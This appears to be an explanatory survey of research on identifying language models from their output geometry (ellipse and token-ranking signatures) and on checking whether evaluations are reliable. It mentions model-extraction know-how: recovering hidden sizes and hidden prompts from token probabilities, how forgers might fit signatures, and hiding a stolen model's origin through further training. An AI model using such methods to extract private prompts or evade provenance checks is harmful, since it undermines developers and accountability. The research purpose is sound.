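- **Stop returning probabilities.** Outsiders could still work them out from other features of the API, although slowly.
- **Remove logit bias**, the setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. This would be effective, but customers use the setting to block unwanted words.
- **Train a model that has no bottleneck.** This would remove the leak completely, at the cost of training a new model.

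They hoped that companies would do none of these, arguing that the leak lets customers check which model they are paying for and that a competitor gains little from knowing the hidden size. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who published a very similar method at the same time, put more emphasis on defences. The case for openness became weaker when *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) found that next-token probabilities reveal far more about a model's hidden prompt than researchers had realized. Hidden prompts may contain private information.

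### The ellipse signature

The 2024 signature is easy to fake, because anyone who has mapped a model's output space can make up new outputs that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses a second constraint that is much harder to copy.

Nearly all current models normalize the hidden vector, or rescale it to a fixed length, before the final multiplication, so the normalized vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying by $W$ stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions.

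For example, suppose the hidden vector has two numbers and a length of 1, and $W$ triples the first number and leaves the second alone. Every possible output $(a, b)$ then satisfies

$$\left(\frac{a}{3}\right)^2 + b^2 = 1$$

The output (1.8, 0.8) could have come from this model because it gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but (1.8, 1.0) could not, because it gives 1.36. A real check works the same way. It requires the parameters of the final layer and the scores for just one token, but not the prompt or the rest of the model.

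The team tested the signature on four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the output spaces of the others, so that the older signature could not identify the model. Each model's outputs were still closest to its own ellipse, by several orders of magnitude. The ellipse even distinguished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

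Every known way to forge an output starts by working out the ellipse. An ellipse in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+3)/2$ unknowns, so a forger needs about that many outputs, or 8.4 million for a hidden size of 4,096. The table gives Finlayson and colleagues' estimates of what these outputs would cost at OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
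| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, if priced like GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The forger must then fit an ellipse to the outputs, and the time this takes grows as $d^6$, where $d$ is the hidden size, so doubling $d$ multiplies the time by 64. The team timed the fitting for sizes up to 256 and extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. They warn that such a long extrapolation is only a rough guide. A faster algorithm could also make forgery practical, since nobody has proved that a forger must fit the ellipse.

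The researchers suggest using the ellipse to settle disputes over whether a company's model produced a harmful output. If the law required companies to give their ellipses to a trusted third party, that party could check the output, provided the user had kept its probabilities as well as its text. A dishonest user could still save genuine outputs and rearrange them to spell out a new sentence. To catch this, the researchers propose either keeping a record of everything the model has produced or checking whether each output's probabilities fit the text that supposedly came before it.

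### The ranking signature

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, June 2026) showed that the ranking of tokens from most to least likely can identify a model without the tokens' probabilities.

A language model whose hidden vector has two numbers can rank four tokens in only 12 of the $4! = 24$ possible orders. The tokens can be drawn as points on a sheet of paper and the hidden vector as a direction. The model ranks the tokens by how far along that direction they lie. As the direction turns, two tokens swap places whenever it is at right angles to the line between their points. Four points form six pairs, and each pair swaps twice in a full turn, which gives 12 rankings.

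There is a formula for any number of tokens and dimensions, provided the rows of $W$ are not specially aligned:

$$N = 2\,(S_0 + S_1 + \dots + S_{d-1})$$

Here $S_0$ is 1, and $S_j$ is the sum of all products of $j$ different whole numbers from 2 to $v-1$. For four tokens in two dimensions, the formula gives $2 \times (1 + 2 + 3) = 12$ orderings. For seven tokens in three dimensions, it gives $2 \times (1 + 20 + 155) = 352$ of the 5,040 possible orderings, or 7%.

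The share of possible token rankings that a model can produce falls extremely fast as models grow. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 400 can produce about $10^{2608}$ of the roughly $10^{130271}$ possible rankings. The chance that an unrelated model could produce the same full ranking is practically zero.

Related models are harder to tell apart, but the signature still distinguishes them. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 full rankings from Pythia 70M and then trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than 0.00013. The updated model could not have produced any of the 100 rankings. They also tested one ranking from Olmo 3 8B against its instruction-tuned version, Olmo 3 8B Instruct. The Instruct version could not have put the first 2,481 tokens in that order, but any shorter part of the ranking would have left the two models indistinguishable.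 Finding this took about 30 minutes.

A forger who has a set of rankings would need to build a matrix that can produce all of them. The paper's main theorem is that this is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find. The proof uses the picture of points on paper. As the direction turns, the ranking changes through a sequence of swaps, but some sequences that look valid don't correspond to any arrangement of points. Mathematicians had already proved that deciding which sequences are possible is this hard in general, and a fast method of forgery would also solve that problem.

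The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the matrices of trained models are hard to forge. The researchers say the difficulty of typical cases is unknown. As further evidence, they generated rankings from a random matrix with 128 tokens and 64 dimensions, and trained a new matrix to reproduce them. This generally failed with more than 50 rankings. With 48, three of five attempts succeeded, but none of the three matrices could produce any of 2,000 other rankings from the original. This is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one method of forgery on a very small matrix.

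The word "unforgeable" in the title also has a narrower meaning than it seems to, because the theorem is about forging a model's parameters. The ellipse paper instead defined forgery as making a single false output that passes the check, and nobody has proved that this is hard for either signature.

The kind of forgery that matters depends on the use. If someone publishes what they claim are a company's leaked weights, an investigator can test whether those weights could produce rankings from the company's API. To pass the test with fake weights, someone would have to forge parameters, so the theorem is relevant. In a dispute over one harmful answer, forging a single output would be enough, and the theorem doesn't protect against that.

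The team also used full rankings to recover an approximate copy of $W$ for Pythia 70M, but the copy was far too rough to forge the signature. They recommend that an API return only roughly the top $d$ tokens, in order, which would preserve the signature while revealing much less about $W$.

### Who can use the signatures

The Olmo comparison needed probabilities for 2,481 tokens, far more than commercial APIs return. A May 2026 survey of APIs in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek all document a maximum of 20 token probabilities per step. Many services return none. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and only 23% of the endpoints returned any probabilities.

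Even documented access can be unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers reported that several GPT-5 models returned server errors when asked for more than one alternative token. In 2025, the ellipse paper noted that OpenAI was the only major company whose API gave enough access, and only for a few models and through workarounds. For now, an outsider will usually need the company's help to check a signature. Cui's watermark is easier to check because an owner can test for it with ordinary questions.

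The signatures are also easy to erase. Any change to a model's final layer alters them, and ordinary further training changes that layer. They can therefore show that an output came from one exact version of a model, but they are poor at tracing modified copies. Someone who steals a model can hide its origin by training it a little more.

This sensitivity could help detect unannounced updates, one of the main uses that Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta proposed in 2024, but Chauvin and colleagues have a simpler method. They repeatedly send a model the single letter "x" and compare the average probabilities of the first token it returns. This can detect a single step of further training, works with the 5 to 20 probabilities that some APIs still provide, and would cost about $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. It shows only that something has changed, so a signature would still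 be needed to identify the model.

### Whether geometry predicts performance

The matrix $W$ identifies a model, and some researchers had hoped that its shape would also indicate how good the model is. Studies of the Pythia models had linked poor performance to a low effective rank, which measures how evenly $W$ uses its available dimensions. If $p_k$ is the share of the matrix's total stretching that falls in direction $k$, then

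$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

Two equally used directions give an effective rank of 2. If one direction accounts for 90% of the stretching and the other for 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained 108 small models that varied in size, amount of data and training settings. Neither effective rank nor the other geometric measures they tried reliably predicted performance. The best models often had a high effective rank, but so did many poor ones, and some models with a low effective rank did well.

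Training settings explained much of the pattern. Increasing the batch size (the number of examples a model processes before each update) consistently raised the effective rank, but performance improved only up to a point and then got worse. Stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, also raised the rank, but its effect on performance depended on the model's size.

The team also tested the claim that a low rank makes small models deteriorate late in training. Pythia 14M's performance worsened just as its rank fell sharply. Neither happened in a model the team trained with the same configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another. When the team used less data and smaller batches, the rank fell but performance did not deteriorate, so a low rank alone can't be the cause.

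But when they compressed the models by storing the weights less precisely, those with the most severely reduced rank lost the most performance. The largest of the 108 models had only 75 million parameters outside its embeddings, and batch size affected rank less in larger models, so these results may not apply to commercial systems.

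## Testing whether evaluations of language models can be trusted

If the shape of a model's final layer doesn't reveal how good the model is, researchers have to test it on tasks, but those tests can also be misleading. Meta-evaluation is the practice of checking whether a test can be trusted. Researchers can repeat an evaluation under slightly different conditions to see whether the result changes, or compare its results with something more trustworthy, such as a much larger test or human judgment. The lab has done both since 2024.

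### When two models' answers are hard to tell apart

A common way to compare two models is to show people an answer from each and ask which they prefer. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the preference may depend on which answers a rater sees. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) showed raters five pairs of summaries of the same news article, all from the same two models. Raters picked the same model only 46% of the time.

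To predict when this will happen, they give each test item a score called separability. They sample five answers from each model and use an automatic measure of text similarity to compare them all. If $s_{AA}$ is the average similarity among model A's own answers, $s_{BB}$ the same for model B, and $s_{AB}$ the average similarity between A's answers and B's, separability is

$$\delta = \max(s_{AA}, s_{BB}) - s_{AB}$$

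Suppose $s_{AA}$ is 0.9, $s_{BB}$ is 0.6 and $s_{AB}$ is 0.3. Separability is 0.6, and any pair of answers will show much the same contrast. If all three values are near 0.9, separability is near zero because both models write almost the same thing. If all three are near 0.3, it is also near zero, because each model's answers vary too much to be distinctive. In both of these cases, a rater could easily prefer A in one pair and B in the next.

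The team checked this with 30 crowdworkers and 200 combinations of a text and two models. When separability was 0.2 or lower, most raters were inconsistent, meaning they chose each model at least once in five comparisons. At about 0.4, fewer than half were inconsistent. Language models acting as raters mostly showed a similar pattern, but they were inconsistent between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, even when separability was high. They also always preferred GPT-3.5 to the older FLAN-T5, while people sometimes disagreed. Two of the three automatic raters were GPT models, which may have favored their own family.

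A high separability score doesn't mean that one model's answer is better. On a sentence simplification benchmark, some items scored high largely because the models wrote answers of different lengths. The score also depends on which two models are compared. News articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset had low separability for most of the newer models, but not when GPT-3.5 was compared with FLAN-T5.

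Ghosh and colleagues also built separability into Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns many pairwise comparisons into a ranking. After each comparison, model A's rating changes from $R_A$ to

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, $E_A$ is the result that the current ratings predict, and $K$ sets how much one comparison counts. They multiply $K$ by a weight:

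$$w = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-6(\delta - 0.4)}}$$

If two models have equal ratings and $K$ is 4, a win normally earns 2 points. With the weight, it earns 0.57 points at a separability of 0.1, 2 points at 0.4, and 3.43 points at 0.7. In a small pilot, the weighting narrowed the gaps between models. Nobody knows the true ranking, so the pilot can't show that the new ratings are more accurate.

Separability measures individual test items by how models behave on them, much as dataset cartography does for individual training examples. The paper doesn't make this comparison or cite the cartography work. It does cite a 2020 method that Swayamdipta helped develop for filtering biased examples out of datasets, and it warns that filtering a test by separability could introduce new biases. The researchers recommend using high-separability items more often instead of discarding the rest.

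### How small a benchmark can be

Running thousands of questions on every new version of a model is expensive, so some researchers use a micro-benchmark instead. Earlier work had suggested that 10 questions might be enough. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta asked whether such a selection ranks models in the same order as the full benchmark, and whether a careful selection beats a random one. They compared four methods:

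- **Anchor Points** groups questions that models tend to find easy or hard together, and picks one from each group to represent the rest.
- **tinyBenchmarks** also picks representatives of groups, but forms the groups with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing.
- **Stratified sampling** groups questions by how confident models are in the correct answer, then picks at random from each group.
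- **Diversity sampling** looks for questions on which the models' confidence follows patterns as different as possible.

The alternatives were to pick questions at random from the whole benchmark or to pick equal numbers at random from each subject. The team used published results for hundreds of models. In each of 50 trials, they generally used the results of 300 models to choose the questions and those of 50 others to test the selection.

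Previous studies had summarized such tests with a single correlation between the two rankings. That can hide failures, because most of the pairs in a varied group of models are easy to rank. Yauney and colleagues instead sorted pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the full benchmark. For each gap $d$, they calculated the agreement $a(d)$, which is how often the better model also came out ahead on the micro-benchmark. The Minimum Detectable Ability Difference (MDAD) is the smallest gap at which this happens at least 80% of the time:

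$$\text{MDAD} = \min\{d : a(d) \geq 0.8\}$$

The 80% threshold is a convention from statistics, and other thresholds gave similar comparisons between methods. The table shows the best MDAD that any method achieved with 10 questions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Full size | Best MDAD with 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 10,631 | 3 points |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 12,032 | 3.5 points |
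| BIG-bench Hard | 24 tasks, many of them requiring reasoning | 5,761 | 6 points |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 448 | 6.5 points |

The paper's abstract gives 4 points for BIG-bench Hard, but its results section gives 6. Anchor Points did best at this size, and the others often did much worse. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random selection needed 20.

For pairs of models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method using 10 questions ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time, when a coin toss would get 50%. If each question counts equally, one answer is worth 10 points, so a 2-point difference is easily lost. With 500 questions, many methods, including random selection, were right more than 90% of the time. On the three larger benchmarks, random selection became competitive at around 250 questions. It is also much simpler, because it doesn't require results from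 hundreds of other models.

Developers often compare models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with about 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method had an MDAD of at least 5, so the researchers conclude that these comparisons are unlikely to be preserved. That wording is a little strong, because when two models differ by less than the MDAD, a method ranks them correctly less than 80% of the time but could still be right more often than not. Even with 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs were too close for most methods to rank reliably.

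Very small tests can still separate models whose scores are far apart. Ten questions chosen by Anchor Points are enough for models more than 4 points apart on MMLU-Pro. In another test, with 100 questions, only 7% of comparisons between models of about 7 billion and 70 billion parameters fell below the 5-point limit. This also explains why earlier researchers could identify the best models with tiny benchmarks, since a top model is usually well ahead of most others. None of the models tested scored above 59% on MMLU-Pro, so the thresholds may differ for stronger models.

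Several of the selection methods rate individual questions by how models respond to them, but other researchers invented those methods. The lab's own measure, MDAD, rates a whole selection of questions. The paper doesn't mention cartography.

### Checking what a benchmark covers

A micro-benchmark can match the full benchmark perfectly and still be useless to someone whose needs the full benchmark doesn't cover. *BenchBrowser*, a search tool from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University, helps users check whether benchmarks cover their needs. Users describe a need, such as "organic chemistry", and the tool finds the relevant test items. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built it on about 70,000 items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks.

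The tool first has GPT-5 mini write three test questions that would suit the user's request. It then converts them to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, finds the existing test items with the most similar numbers, and has GPT-5 mini remove any that are clearly off topic. This takes about five seconds. Writing sample questions first helps because test items rarely name the skill they test. For broad topics, an automatic judge rated 89% of the results at least partly relevant, compared with 76% when the tool searched with the user's own words. For specific everyday tasks, such as tips for winter gardening, writing sample questions made no real difference.

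For the human evaluation, ten people who work in natural language processing rated the top 20 results for each of 71 requests. Three of them rated each result as relevant (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0), for a total of 4,260 judgments.

| Type of request | Average human rating | Average automatic rating |
|---|---|---|
| Broad topics | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Skills | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Everyday applications | 0.74 | 0.75 |
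| Requests with a dedicated benchmark | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| New requests from practitioners | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The first three rows are probably too favorable, because people checked only the ten requests of each type that the automatic judge had rated highest. The last row wasn't selected this way, so it is a better guide to ordinary use. Agreement between the human raters was low, but most disagreements were about whether an item was fully or partly relevant.

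Diddee and colleagues then used the tool to look for gaps. When they searched for tests of writing a function in Python, the automatic judge rated 87% of the results fully relevant, compared with 10% for the programming language Go. A high score for "coding" may therefore be a poor measure of a model's ability in Go.

They also checked whether different tests of the same ability rank eight models in the same order. Some did, while others ranked them in nearly the opposite order. The models that did best on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on retrieved passage-completion items about the same subject. The two sets may test different abilities, so the disagreement doesn't show which ranking is right. For example, the dedicated benchmark for "solving puzzles" has questions about the colors of objects on a desk, while one retrieved item is a crossword beginner's request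 for help.

BenchBrowser works with individual test items, as cartography does with training examples, but it measures their relevance rather than their difficulty or informativeness. Its paper doesn't cite cartography, but it cites the micro-benchmark study because the team had to account for small sets of items giving less stable rankings.

### Hallucination metrics that disagree with people

Some tests have no fixed answers to score, so researchers often use automatic metrics to detect hallucinations in free text. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with Apple, tested how well these metrics work across four datasets, 37 models and five decoding methods (ways of choosing each next token).

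Two of the datasets came with labeled responses. In Begin, people had marked whether a chatbot's replies were faithful to a source text. HaluEval contained correct responses alongside false ones written by ChatGPT. The table shows how well each metric reproduced these labels, using an average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound responses, weighted by how common each was. Random guessing would score about 0.50 to 0.56. The first three columns of scores are for parts of Begin.

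| Metric | How it works | CMU | TopicalChat | Wikipedia | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | A language model judges the response | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Critic | A classifier trained on dialogue | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| K-BertScore | Compares the meaning of response and source | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Q² | Asks questions about the response and checks the answers against the source | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
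| UniEval consistency | A model trained to check factual agreement | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Only the language model judge did reasonably well everywhere. The paper calls it GPT-4, but according to its appendix, the team used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Critic did well on Begin but no better than guessing on HaluEval. Some of the better scores are misleading. UniEval scored 0.75 on the CMU data only because it labeled 2,949 of the 2,950 responses as hallucinations, and most of them were.

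On the other two datasets, the team generated new responses with the 37 models and found that the metrics often conflicted. Gemma models, for example, tended to decline to answer, which scored low on K-BertScore but higher on Critic and with the language model judge. Only the language model judge's scores consistently showed larger models hallucinating less.

Kulkarni and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning and decoding methods that favor the most probable text both reduce hallucination. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the metrics disagree with people's judgments, because the new responses had no human labels. These conclusions therefore depend on the same metrics that the study had found unreliable, although the better metrics did support them.

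### Explanations for different school levels

*ELI-Why*, the benchmark of "why" questions, also used human judgment as its standard. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer 400 of the questions at elementary school, high school and graduate school levels. Raters who didn't know the intended level said which one each explanation suited, and most often chose high school. Their choices matched the intended level for 50% of GPT-4's explanations, closer to the 33% expected from guessing than to the 79% for explanations curated by lay people.

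The comparison is somewhat uneven because the lay people were the researchers themselves, who searched the web for explanations that suited each level and discussed which to keep. They did this for only 40 questions. The result shows that GPT-4 did worse than careful people with a search engine, but not that it did worse than people writing their own explanations.

In a second study, adults with different levels of education judged whether an explanation taught them something new that connected with what they already knew. The web explanations did about 20% better than GPT-4's in relative terms, even though the team had picked GPT-4 explanations that the first group of raters had judged to be at the right level. Physics graduates were the hardest to satisfy. Only 19% of questions had a GPT-4 explanation that was both informative to them and written for their level.

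Automatic measures gave mixed evidence that GPT-4 adapted its explanations to each level. The explanations became longer and used more uncommon words as the level rose, but when Joshi and colleagues converted a standard readability score into school grades, explanations for all three levels mostly fell between high school and college. Three smaller open models showed the same overlap. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and the team used one simple prompt for each level, so the figures don't show how well newer models adapt.

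### Rating texts singly and side by side

The format of a test can also change its result. Earlier research had found that language models associate African-American Vernacular English (AAVE) with more negative traits than Standard American English, even when nobody names the dialect. Those tests showed a model one text at a time. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) showed models the same text in both dialects together. All eight authors, including Ranjit, Finlayson and Swayamdipta, are at USC.

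They used 2,019 tweets in AAVE that crowdworkers had rewritten in Standard American English with the same intent. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini (presumably GPT-4o mini) rated each version from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. To measure bias on a trait, the researchers divided the average difference between the two versions' scores by the standard deviation of those differences:

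$$d = \frac{\text{mean difference}}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}}$$

If the standard version scores 0.4 points higher for intelligence on average and the standard deviation is 0.5, $d$ is 0.8, which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

The models favored the standard versions on nearly every trait even when they rated tweets one at a time. The effects were mostly small to moderate, and were largest for how articulate or coherent a tweet seemed. Side-by-side rating generally increased them, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect grew by about 52%. Naming the dialects increased the side-by-side bias further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. But several other versions of Llama didn't consistently show more bias when rating tweets side by side unless the prompt named the dialects, so the paper's title is too general.

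An employer who tests a hiring tool on one application at a time could therefore underestimate how biased the tool is when it ranks applicants against each other. The study didn't test this directly, since it measured ratings of tweets rather than hiring decisions.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the training shrank the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section reports that the gaps for both grew. When the model compared the two versions side by side, the training widened the gap for eight of the 12 traits.
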